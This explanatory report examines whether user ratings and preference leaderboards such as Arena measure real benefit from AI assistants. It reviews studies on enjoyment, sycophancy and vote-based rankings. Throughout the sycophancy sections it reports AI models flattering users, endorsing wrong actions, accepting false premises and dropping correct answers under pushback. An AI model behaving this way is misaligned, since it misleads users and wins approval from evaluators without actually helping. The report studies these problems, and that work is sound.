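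Felt collaboration can matter more directly by affecting whether people use a system at all. In the library example, 10 percent of forms completed with assistant A contain a mistake, compared with 30 percent for B. Suppose that 40 percent of forms contain a mistake when patrons work alone. If a share $u$ of patrons uses an assistant with error rate $e$, the overall error rate is

$$E = ue + (1-u)\,0.40.$$

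If 30 percent of patrons are willing to use A and 90 percent are willing to use B, the overall rate of correct forms is 31 percent with either assistant. A is the better assistant, but it does no more good than B because so few people want to use it. The library therefore has a reason to make A more pleasant, even if it cares only about correct forms.

This argument supports measuring both whether people will use an assistant and how much it helps them when they do, but it doesn't make a high rating evidence that the forms are correct. If the library could persuade 60 percent of patrons to use A, and A's accuracy stayed the same, the overall error rate would fall to 22 percent.

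### When enjoyment and performance agree

Experience and performance are often correlated. In *Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI*, Russell, Shah and colleagues (2025) had 20 people do four kinds of task in Microsoft Word, once with the Copilot assistant and once without. Participants rated each experience from 0 to 10. The researchers scored the reading answers against a key and graded the other work themselves.

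| Task | Change in experience rating with Copilot | Quality with Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | +2.25 | Higher |
| Planning an event | +1.35 | Higher |
| Writing a poem | +1.80 | No clear change |
| Reflecting on a favourite film or album | −0.55 (not significant) | No clear change |

For reading and planning, people had a better experience and did better work. For personal reflection, neither their experience nor their work changed significantly. Only the poems show a clear split between the two. People may simply have enjoyed writing poems with Copilot, so the split doesn't mean they were mistaken. For planning, the paper's statistics show an increase in enjoyment, but a figure caption reports no change.

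These are averages over 20 people, so they don't show whether the individuals who enjoyed a task more also did it better. Grading was also less consistent for poems than for plans, which could hide a real change in quality. Still, the results make it hard to argue that enjoyable assistance is generally worse. An assistant can answer a reading question correctly and also save the user effort.

### When the experience is part of the goal

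For some activities, a better result can't fully make up for a worse experience. *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (Zhi, Long and colleagues, 2026) asked 400 people to interpret three poems. One group worked alone, another saw one AI interpretation of each poem, and the last group could look at three AI interpretations of each. Trained graders scored the participants' interpretations from 1 to 5, and participants rated how much they enjoyed reading each poem from 1 to 7.

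A single AI interpretation improved both performance and enjoyment. Three interpretations improved performance by less and did not increase enjoyment. Some participants wrote that they couldn't compete with the AI or that it had left them nothing to say. The enjoyment gains from a single interpretation came from people who had taken no college humanities courses.

Within the group that saw one interpretation, the people who copied it got the best scores and enjoyed the poems least:

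| Participants | Interpretation score (1–5) | Enjoyment (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.65 | 5.49 |
| One AI interpretation, little overlap with it | 2.30 | 6.12 |
| One AI interpretation, high overlap | 2.38 | 6.00 |
| One AI interpretation, complete overlap | 3.56 | 4.96 |

Participants were randomly assigned to work with or without AI, but those with AI chose how much to copy. People who disliked a poem may have copied to finish sooner, so copying didn't necessarily reduce their enjoyment. The high scores also largely measure the AI's work. If the purpose of reading a poem is to find meaning in it, someone who copies an answer scores well but misses much of that purpose.

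People are also willing to give up some performance for someone else's enjoyment. In two experiments, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, asked 800 people to play the role of a manager and assign projects to either a human worker or an AI. They told the "managers" how accurate each would be, and how much more or less the worker would enjoy the project than their alternative task. The researchers then fitted the choices with the model

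$$\Pr(\text{human}) = \sigma\big(\beta_0 + \beta_a(x_h - x_{AI}) + \beta_e\,\rho\big),$$

where $x_h$ and $x_{AI}$ are the two accuracies, $\rho$ is the worker's relative enjoyment, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. The ratio $\beta_a/\beta_e$ is an exchange rate, the number of enjoyment points needed to make up for one point of accuracy.

In the first experiment, with 200 participants, the worker's enjoyment had to be 3.46 points higher to offset each point by which the AI was more accurate. The second experiment varied the stakes, and this exchange rate rose from 2.96 for low-stakes projects to 4.03 for medium-stakes and 6.11 for high-stakes ones. Managers also gave more weight to sparing the worker an unpleasant task than to giving them an enjoyable one, except when the stakes were low.

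These decisions show that many people regard enjoyment as a legitimate reason to accept a less accurate result. But the workers were imaginary, so the decisions don't show how much of their own performance people would give up to enjoy their work. The managers could make the trade-off deliberately because they saw accuracy and enjoyment as separate numbers. A library that knows only that patrons rated B at 4.5 can't tell how much accuracy it would give up to please them.

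### What feedback people need to judge benefit

Practice with a tool doesn't necessarily teach people how much it helps. A developer in the METR trial completed about 15 jobs, with times that varied widely for reasons unrelated to AI. The uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so one developer's estimate would be about

$$\sqrt{\frac{246}{15}} \approx 4$$

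times as uncertain as the estimate from all 246 jobs. If we apply this to the logarithm of the time ratio and assume that individuals' times vary about as much as the group's, a developer who measured a 19 percent slowdown would have an interval from about a third less time to more than twice as much. Even careful notes would tell that person very little about whether AI helped.

To judge how much time AI saves them, people therefore need pooled results from many comparable tasks, done with and without AI in random order. The recorded times should include checking and fixing the AI's output. An employer could collect these results and show them to staff, although METR's second trial suggests that many would resist giving up AI for half their tasks. Assigning everyone the same tasks would stop staff from holding back the ones they most want AI's help with, but those tasks may not resemble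 their normal work.

Patrons need a check from outside the conversation to judge quality. They can't learn from experience that assistant B makes mistakes if nobody tells them the form was wrong. The check should also arrive while they still remember what they did, but they may not find out about a mistake on a tax form until a year later, if at all.

Benefits that come later have to be measured later, for example with another task done without help, as in the scaffolds experiment. Kewenig and colleagues suggest that designers also make the value of extra effort visible during the work and in the finished result. For example, assistant A could tell patrons that it is asking about a receipt because a missing one would change the tax due. This might make their ratings more accurate, but an explanation could also persuade patrons that a useless question was worthwhile. To tell the difference,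 the library would have to check whether ratings rose only for questions that prevented mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that feedback can correct self-assessment. Kewenig and colleagues cite a study in which people changed their estimates of how much they had contributed to a conversation with AI after seeing a record of who had shaped its goals. METR's staff may have lowered their estimates of AI's value for a similar reason. But nobody can determine whether AI helped with a particular task from a general warning that people overestimate it, and someone who takes the warning too seriously will underestimate AI instead.

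## What flattery and agreement do to ratings

Patrons who can't check a tax form themselves have to judge the assistant by other signs, and agreement is one of the most welcome. If people give higher ratings to sycophantic replies, which flatter them or agree too readily, an evaluator who relies on ratings will favour assistants that avoid correcting people.

In an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues examined records of which responses people preferred. People tended to prefer responses that agreed with the user's views, even when those responses were no more truthful. Sycophancy became widely known as a problem in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. Since then, researchers have had thousands of people talk to more and less sycophantic versions of the same models.

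### Four kinds of sycophancy

Suppose a library patron wants to deduct the cost of feeding a pet cat as a business expense. An assistant could please the patron in several ways:

- It could flatter the patron by praising such careful record-keeping.
- It could validate the patron by saying that anyone would feel entitled to the deduction.
- It could accept the patron's framing and explain where to enter the cost, without asking what the cat has to do with the business.
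- It could correctly say that the cost isn't deductible, then give up that answer when the patron insists.

Flattery and validation needn't put a mistake on the form, but accepting a false assumption or abandoning a correct answer probably will.

These behaviours don't always go together. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave the model GPT-5.4-mini three sets of instructions. An "objective" persona put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, a "soft" sycophantic persona disagreed only gently, and a "hard" one agreed even when the user was wrong. The default version had no special instructions. The table gives the results of automated tests, in percent:

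| Persona | Validated the user | Accepted the user's framing | Cleared both sides of one conflict | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50.1 | 20.3 | 19.4 | 81.9 |
| Default | 78.4 | 50.5 | 24.6 | 59.6 |
| Soft sycophantic | 94.3 | 58.8 | 40.7 | 44.7 |
| Hard sycophantic | 94.3 | 71.6 | 62.7 | 8.7 |

For the third test, Naveed and Fain described the same conflict from each person's point of view and counted how often the model told both that they had done nothing wrong. For the last, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a different answer. The two sycophantic personas validated users equally often, but the hard one abandoned correct answers far more quickly. When nobody pushed back, all four personas scored between 53 and 55 percent on a general knowledge test, so the instructions changed how the model responded to pushback rather than its general knowledge.

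People also react differently to different kinds of sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people read conversations between a chatbot and a user, then rate the chatbot. The ratings fell into three groups, which the researchers called uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement about the conversation. Readers tended to think well of chatbots that seemed excited and badly of obsequious ones, and their views of uncritically agreeable ones were mixed. But these readers didn't take part in the conversations, and flattery may be easier to spot when it is aimed at someone else.

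### Advice about personal conflicts

The best-known experiments on how people rate sycophantic advice are by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested 11 models, which affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. Some of the test cases were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models affirmed the poster's actions 51 percent of the time.

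Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments, with the main analyses set in advance and 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, participants imagined being someone the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. One also varied the reply's tone, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model for eight turns.

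The table shows the estimated effect of sycophancy, in points on seven-point scales:

| Participant's rating | Scenarios, tone varied | Scenarios, source varied | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

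In the live chats, people who talked to the sycophantic model felt about 25 percent more in the right, were about 10 percent less willing to repair the conflict, and were 13 percent more inclined to return to the model. Across the three experiments, people rated sycophantic replies about 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of those who received disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who received sycophantic advice.

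Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". The models' wording may be one reason. Stanford (2026) gives the example of a user who had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed. The model wrote that the user's actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship, but didn't say they were right. That sounds more like a balanced assessment than flattery. In the experiment that varied the source of the advice, sycophancy had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

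The experiments have important limits. All participants lived in the United States and used English, and people elsewhere may expect more or less agreement from an adviser. Immediately after the interaction, participants reported what they intended to do, which is weaker evidence than whether they later apologised or came back to the AI. In the live chats, nobody had heard the other side of the conflict, so some of those who left feeling more justified may have been right. The scenarios are better evidence of distorted judgement, because the forum had already found the person to be at fault.

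The experiments also had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval, so they compared only approval with disapproval. If $Q$ is the average quality rating, the difference they measured has two parts:

$$Q_{\text{approve}} - Q_{\text{disapprove}} = (Q_{\text{approve}} - Q_{\text{neutral}}) + (Q_{\text{neutral}} - Q_{\text{disapprove}}).$$

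In the live chats, a reward for agreement and a penalty for criticism add up to 0.46 points, but the experiment can't show how much each contributes.

Another objection came from Shaoshuai Meng, who argued in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, that online comments may be a poor standard for comparison because people are often sycophantic in real life too (reported in Simanaitis 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). A friend might have affirmed the user as readily as the AI did. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single human standard fits, since people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, sometimes all at once. They had chosen people with no stake in the conflict for the comparison because users often see AI as neutral, and said that whether close friends would differ more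 or less from AI remains an open question.

Meng's objection affects the claim that models affirm users 49 percent more often than people do, but not the experiments on ratings, which compared two versions of an AI with each other.

### Agreement compared with neutral replies

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included the neutral condition that Cheng and colleagues lacked. They made a sycophantic version of GPT-4o that supported the user's views and a neutral version that offered several perspectives without taking sides. Both had the same instructions about tone. Because the model leans towards agreement, they used a second step to remove any affirming language left in the neutral version's replies.

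In one of the five main studies, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the sycophantic version or one that gave neutral replies. People rated the sycophantic version 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for esteem support (recognising their strengths). They rated the two about equally for practical advice and new perspectives.

In a further experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation about a conflict with the sycophantic version did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral version. This suggests that some of the difference Cheng and colleagues found may have come from disapproving replies making people reconsider, rather than from agreement making them more stubborn. The two teams asked different questions, though, so the results don't directly conflict.

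Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 participants hold three-turn conversations with unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, in random order, and then pick the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version was the choice of 54.6 percent of participants, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

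The preference was clear but far from unanimous. With 500 people, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so between half and three-fifths of people like these would prefer the sycophantic version. Many of the others may have wanted something different from the conversation. An evaluator who recorded only the winner would miss this split. They would also miss that people chose the sycophantic version because they felt understood, and might conclude that its advice was better.

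### A more accurate persona with lower ratings

Naveed and Fain also tested their four personas with people. In one study, 200 participants each talked to one persona about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On a five-point scale, average satisfaction was 3.76 for the objective persona and 4.41 for the default. Trust was also lower for the objective persona, at 3.73 compared with 4.26.

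Making the model more sycophantic than the default did not raise satisfaction further. The default had the highest average of the four, although it did not differ significantly from the two sycophantic personas. It may already have been agreeable enough, since it validated users in 78 percent of the automated tests. Another possible explanation is that an average of 4.41 out of 5 leaves little room for improvement. Extra sycophancy might have raised the ratings of a blunter model.

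Naveed and Fain call the pattern an "accuracy–approval gap". Participants gave lower ratings to the persona that kept 81.9 percent accuracy under pressure than to the default, which kept 59.6 percent. But the accuracy figures come from factual questions and a simulated user, while the ratings come from discussions of opinions with no correct answer, so no participant chose a wrong answer over a right one. The result still shows that instructions that make a model more reliable can also make it less popular, so approval is a risky target.

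It isn't clear what people disliked about the objective persona. It had instructions to point out problems in users' reasoning, while the sycophantic personas had instructions to be supportive as well as to agree, so tone and agreement changed together. The largest gap was in ratings of respect, where the objective persona scored 0.78 points below the default after statistical adjustment. Participants may have found its manner cold, or they may have found even polite disagreement disrespectful.

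The objective persona may also have made people less sure of their opinions. Their confidence fell in 13.9 percent of discussions, compared with 3.6 percent for the default, though the evidence for a difference across all four personas was borderline. A drop in confidence could benefit people who had been overconfident, but it is unlikely to feel like a benefit at the time.

In the second study, 198 people each wrote two emails, such as a complaint about noisy neighbours, and revised them using one persona's feedback. An LLM judge scored the drafts from 0 to 5. People added about 15 words on average after feedback from the objective persona and 9 after feedback from the default, but the objective persona's feedback did not lead to detectably better final emails. Adjusted for first-draft quality, the difference was 0.03 points (confidence interval −0.13 to 0.18). Someone who preferred the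 more agreeable assistant would therefore have lost little or nothing in quality on a simple email.

### Misleading help that people didn't notice

Agreement does more harm when the user has a mistaken idea and the task depends on correcting it. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to repair two faulty machine-learning programs. Each student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, with 10 to 15 minutes for each. A separate model identified any misconceptions in the student's question. The sycophantic chatbot supported these misconceptions, while the less sycophantic one usually corrected them. When a question contained no misconception, the two chatbots behaved similarly.

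The researchers measured improvement with the F1 score, as in the Copilot study, on a scale from the original program to one with all the planted errors fixed:

$$\text{improvement} = \frac{F1_{\text{student}} - F1_{\text{original}}}{F1_{\text{fixed}} - F1_{\text{original}}}.$$

Students achieved 49.3 percent of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot and 4.8 percent with the sycophantic one. The second figure was not significantly different from zero. Yet students gave the two chatbots similar ratings for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. In interviews, 12 of the 24 students said they had noticed no difference, and five noticed only differences unrelated to agreement, such as formatting.

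Some ratings did reflect the difference between the chatbots. Students gave the less sycophantic one higher marks for suggesting alternative ideas, and felt more engaged when using it. They also believed, correctly, that they had improved the program more with it. They could see the program's performance scores as they worked, which is better feedback than most people get when using a chatbot. But some blamed themselves for their poor results with the sycophantic chatbot. One thought it had been less useful because they had chosen their questions badly, and another because their questions hadn't been open-ended enough.

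So students in this experiment didn't rate the more sycophantic chatbot higher, but they didn't rate it lower for helpfulness or reliability either. That would be enough to mislead an evaluator who used those ratings to choose between the two chatbots. With only 24 students, the study could have missed moderate differences in those ratings, though it detected the much larger difference in performance. The less sycophantic chatbot also had an unusual advantage, because the model that identified misconceptions had access to the solutions. An ordinary chatbot would sometimes miss the student's mistake.

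People can trust a model less and rely on it less when they recognise that it has agreed with something wrong. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), an experiment with 100 participants, people who used a model that agreed with factual errors relied on it only 58 percent of the time and reported less trust in it after the task. The students in Bo's study were novices with a subtle problem, so they had less chance of noticing when the model was wrong. One said that wrong information is easy to spot in a field you know well, but that they couldn't tell in this task.

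An assistant can be somewhat sycophantic and still be useful. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which the default model was measurably sycophantic, but talking to it still made people's choices less polarised on average, and more accurate where there was a correct answer. Making the model more sycophantic weakened the effect on polarisation. The useful information in the default model's replies outweighed the agreement, so people who rated it highly may have had good reason to.

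### Liking over several weeks

Most of these ratings came within minutes of a single conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. In three groups, each person had 12 conversations about personal matters with the sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of the AI, while a fourth group used no AI. The topics involved questionable choices, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, where automatic approval could do harm.

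After each session, people who used the sycophantic version felt better, found the conversation more helpful and felt more understood than those who used the neutral one. The feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, even though the AI kept no memory of earlier conversations. But people felt no more understood by other humans, and became no more willing to accept that their views might be wrong. The three versions also had similar effects on emotional wellbeing.

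By the end, users of the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that being easily understood by an AI makes human relationships look worse by comparison. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

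Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a longer trial that changed warmth and sociability instead of agreement. They asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a version of the model Llama-3.1-70B for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. To vary its behaviour, they added a fixed pattern $v$ to the model's internal activity $h$:

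$$h' = h + \lambda v.$$

Positive values of $\lambda$ produced more humour, simulated emotion and signs of interest in a relationship with the user. Negative values made the model colder and more formal. The table compares all the relationship-seeking versions with all the relationship-avoiding ones:

| Rating (0–100) | Average advantage of relationship-seeking versions |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
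| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |

People enjoyed the sociable versions more without finding them more helpful. They also preferred moderate sociability to the most intense kind.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by about 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the colder ones rose by 0.19. An evaluator who stopped after one session would have overestimated the lasting advantage almost threefold.

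Sadness at the end of conversations, a sign of attachment, however, increased over the month, and more steeply for the relationship-seeking versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less. People at first liked conversations about emotional subjects more than political ones, but most of that advantage faded, and they found the emotional ones less helpful overall. Four weeks of use brought no detectable benefit to psychological or social health.

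Over time, people felt more understood by Ibrahim's sycophantic AI but less understood by every version of Kirk's, with the fastest decline for the sociable ones. The appeal of affirmation may fade more slowly than that of sociability, but the trials also used different models, questions and topics, and half of Kirk's participants were discussing politics. The wellbeing results were more alike. In both trials, people liked some versions better without becoming measurably happier or healthier, so a high rating after a personal conversation is poor evidence of later benefit. It isn't evidence of serious harm either, since neither trial found a general decline in wellbeing.

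### Agreement, warmth or both

A friendly assistant that corrects people and a curt one that agrees with them might get similar ratings for different reasons. To separate the effects of tone and agreement, researchers have to vary them independently.

In the first of their scenario experiments, Cheng and colleagues tested approving and disapproving replies, each in a warm, human-like style and a neutral, machine-like one. Approval raised ratings of quality and trust, and increased people's intention to return. The warm style had no significant overall effect on any of these. Warmth therefore can't explain why people preferred sycophantic replies in that experiment, although a single written reply may be too little for warmth to have much influence.

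Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, found that tone can change how people react to agreement. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either gave both sides throughout or adapted to the participant's opinion, and either paid compliments or kept a neutral tone. These were the average ratings of how authentic it seemed, from 1 to 7:

| Tone | Gave both sides | Adapted to the participant |
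|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |

Adapting to the participant's opinion raised a chatbot's perceived authenticity by 0.38 points when its tone was neutral, but lowered it by 0.48 points when it also paid compliments. Participants tended to put more trust in chatbots they found more authentic. Agreement may have seemed like an independent judgement when the tone was neutral, and like an attempt to win people over when it came with compliments. The evidence is fairly weak, however, because participants barely noticed the difference in tone. They rated the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for qualities such as warmth and friendliness, compared with 4.81 for the neutral ones.

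Other results also suggest that people tire of obvious flattery. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants judged replies that ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic. Moderate validation seemed to increase trust and perceived competence, but more validation generally didn't make the AI seem warmer, except in conflicts about personal relationships. Individual reactions also vary. One of Bo's students said that friendliness made it easier to ask questions, while another took an agreeable tone as a warning that the answer might be wrong.

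Agreement can even affect ratings that seem to be about accuracy, such as ratings of bias. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reported that, across three experiments with 3,285 people, participants saw chatbots that agreed with their politics as unbiased and ones that challenged them as highly biased. Validation made the sycophantic chatbots enjoyable, while one-sided facts made participants' opinions more extreme. An assistant could acknowledge why someone holds a view and still give the facts on both sides, which might preserve much of the enjoyment with less distortion.

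The experiments suggest that people rate an assistant higher when it is warm and when it agrees with them. Warmth mainly makes the assistant more likeable and engaging, at least at first, and Kirk's trial found almost no effect on helpfulness. Agreement can also raise ratings of quality, trust and fairness, which evaluators are more likely to mistake for evidence that the advice was good. The size of agreement's effect is uncertain because the largest differences come from comparisons with an AI that criticised people. Compared with neutral or default models, extra agreement raised ratings less or not at all, depending on the question.

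Sycophancy and empathy are hard for users to separate. Ibrahim and colleagues kept the instructions about tone the same across versions, but people felt better understood by the version that agreed with them. Rehani and colleagues likewise found that people tended to see sycophantic chatbots as more empathetic. These results give some support to the concern in Meng's letter that reducing sycophancy could make AI seem less empathetic and so less appealing.

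## How preference leaderboards turn votes into rankings

Preference leaderboards are public rankings of AI models computed from people's votes between pairs of unlabelled assistants, like the choices Ibrahim and colleagues asked people to make. The best known began in 2023 as a research project called Chatbot Arena. It later became a company, LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. Reuters reported that the company was worth $1.7 billion that month. By June, its paid evaluation service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

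### From a prompt to a vote

Suppose a visitor asks Arena whether they can deduct the cost of a home office. Two models answer side by side. One answer explains in four sentences that the deduction depends on whether the visitor is self-employed. The other fills a page with headings and bold type, and gets one of the limits wrong. The visitor votes for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad" before seeing the models' names.

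*Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines 135,634 votes from April to July 2025. The left answer won 35.8 percent of the time and the right answer 36.7 percent. The other 27.5 percent were ties or "both bad" votes.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes filters that remove votes where an answer revealed the model's identity and votes from people whose choices look arbitrary. Since May 2026, Arena has also counted some votes from people who came to chat with a single model. It turns a tenth of those sessions into comparisons between two random models. These people can skip the vote, and Arena ignores skips, so every vote it counts from these sessions picks a winner.

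### From votes to scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives each AI model a single strength. If models A and B have strengths $a$ and $b$, the chance that a voter picks A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^a}{e^a + e^b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-b)}}.$$

A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. With those strengths, the number of wins the formula predicts for each model equals the model's actual number of wins.

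If A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, and there are no other votes, then $a - b = \ln(64/36)$, or about 0.58. If B also wins 64 of 100 against a third model, C, the formula predicts that A would beat C 76 percent of the time, even if nobody has compared them. Such predictions let Arena rank hundreds of models without testing every pair many times. The prediction will be wrong if, for example, C is especially good at whatever A does badly. When voters want different things, the fitted order roughly follows each model's average win rate (known as a Borda count), which may not match any individual voter's order.

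Strengths such as 0.58 are awkward to read, so Arena converts them to a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess:

$$R = C + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,a.$$

The constant $C$ only sets where the scale starts. One unit of strength is worth about 174 points, and the chance of winning becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}.$$

The text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November 2026 used 9,241,799 votes on 427 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1,527 points. The table converts some gaps into win rates, with a tie counted as half a win:

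| Gap in points | Stronger model's expected win rate | Example from the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 51.0% | First place against second |
| 34 | 54.9% | First place against fifteenth |
| 50 | 57.1% | |
| 100 | 64.0% | |
| 222 | 78.2% | First place against Granite 4.1 8B, a small model |

A model with a 50-point lead over another wins about 57% of the votes between them, and one with a 100-point lead wins about 64%. Someone who switched from the fifteenth-placed model to the leader would prefer the leader's answer only about 55% of the time. Even the small Granite model would win more than 20% of its comparisons with the leader.

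Exact ranks are unreliable when scores are this close. Since November 2025, Arena has published a "rank spread" beside each rank, which gives the best and worst positions the model could hold given the uncertainty in all the scores. If every score were uncertain by 3.5 points in either direction, Claude Fable 5.2, in eighth place with 1,502 points, could be anywhere from fifth to thirteenth.

Chess federations update Elo ratings after each game, and someone has to choose the setting that controls the size of each update. Researchers quoted in the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) found that Elo rankings of AI models depended heavily on such settings. The Bradley–Terry method has no such settings and fits all the votes at once, so the researchers suggest it for large datasets in which each AI model has about the same number of comparisons.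 Arena's dataset is large, but some models appear in it much more often than others.

Ties are harder to deal with because the basic Bradley–Terry formula has no place for them, so evaluators commonly give each model half a win. A vote of "both are bad" then has the same effect as a tie between two excellent answers, which is partly why voters can become stricter over time without changing the order. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) questions whether a tie shows that two models are equally strong. Ties are especially common on very easy questions and on those with objective answers, where a weak model may do as well as a strong one. Counting those ties as evidence of equal strength pulls the two models' scores together.

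### Length, formatting and tone

In the home-office example, many visitors would choose the longer answer because it looks more thorough, much as people in Smith and colleagues' tests favoured the chatbot with longer replies. Tone probably matters too, and the experiments on sycophancy suggest that agreeing with the voter also helps.

Arena's main remedy is style control, which adds measurable features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula:

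$$\ln \frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = a - b + \sum_k \beta_k x_k.$$

Each $x_k$ is the difference between the two answers on one feature, such as length or the number of headings, lists or bold phrases. Each $\beta_k$ is the advantage associated with that feature. The fit can separate these advantages from the models' strengths because each model's answers vary in these features. If A beats B more often when A's answer is the longer one, the extra wins count towards length and not towards A's strength.

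Suppose A beats B 60 percent of the time, which is a lead of about 0.40 in strength, or 69 points. Suppose also that A's answers are typically longer and that the extra length accounts for 0.25 of this lead. With style control, A's lead falls to 0.15, or 26 points, and its expected win rate against an equally long answer from B is 54 percent.

When Arena introduced style control in August 2024, GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Arena made style control the default for text in 2025. It went back to the ordinary formula for ranking models that search the web, after noticing that style affected votes differently in those comparisons.

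The same method can correct for other biases. Arena found that people favoured the answer on the left in the votes from converted single-model chats. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Perhaps those answers fitted better with what came before, or people had chosen that company's model because they already liked its style. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias.

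Style control can overcorrect. Some questions need a long answer, and voters may choose the longer of two answers because it includes something the other left out. The regression can't distinguish a useful extra paragraph from padding, so it attributes part of the benefit of completeness to length.

The correction also can't remove the effect of persuasive content, because it only adjusts for features that someone has counted. If the short home-office answer dropped its warning about self-employment and used the space to compliment the visitor's record-keeping, its length and formatting would stay the same, so any votes it gained would raise the model's strength. Arena could try to score persuasiveness, but clear and well-supported explanations are persuasive too, and penalising persuasion in general would penalise them as well.

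### Evidence that the votes track quality

Voters write their own prompts, so developers can't train a model on the answers in advance. Fixed benchmarks are much more vulnerable to this kind of training. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) report that OpenAI stopped publishing results on a well-known programming benchmark in February 2026, after an audit found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions. But not all of Arena's prompts are new. Jung and colleagues found 205 versions of "How many 'r's are there in strawberry?", a popular question for testing models.

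Voters also agree fairly well with experts. In an early test by Arena's founders, graduate students served as the experts, judging a sample of comparisons and checking the facts. Ordinary voters agreed with them 72 to 83 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79 to 90 percent. The founders attributed most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. But the sample compared GPT-4 Turbo with much weaker models, so the better answer was often obvious. Voters and experts might agree less when comparing today's leading models, whose scores are only a few points apart.

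Arena's ranking also resembles those of some other evaluations. AlpacaEval, in which an LLM judge chooses between answers, had a rank correlation of 0.94 with Arena, which rose to 0.98 when AlpacaEval's developers corrected for answer length. This agreement makes it unlikely that Arena's order is due merely to who happened to vote. It is weaker evidence that the order reflects correctness, because an LLM judge may favor the same qualities in an answer as human voters do.

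In November 2025, Arena introduced a separate ranking based on the 5.5 percent of prompts that show the most specific and demanding reasoning. Arena reports that these prompts separate models more sharply, but voters could still be choosing the wrong answers.

### Who votes, and on what

Visitors choose whether to use Arena and what to ask, so the prompts reflect their interests. About 30 percent of the prompts in Jung and colleagues' data concerned programming and software. That share had not fallen by November 2026, when Arena (2026) counted 3,086,586 votes in its software category, a third of all text votes.

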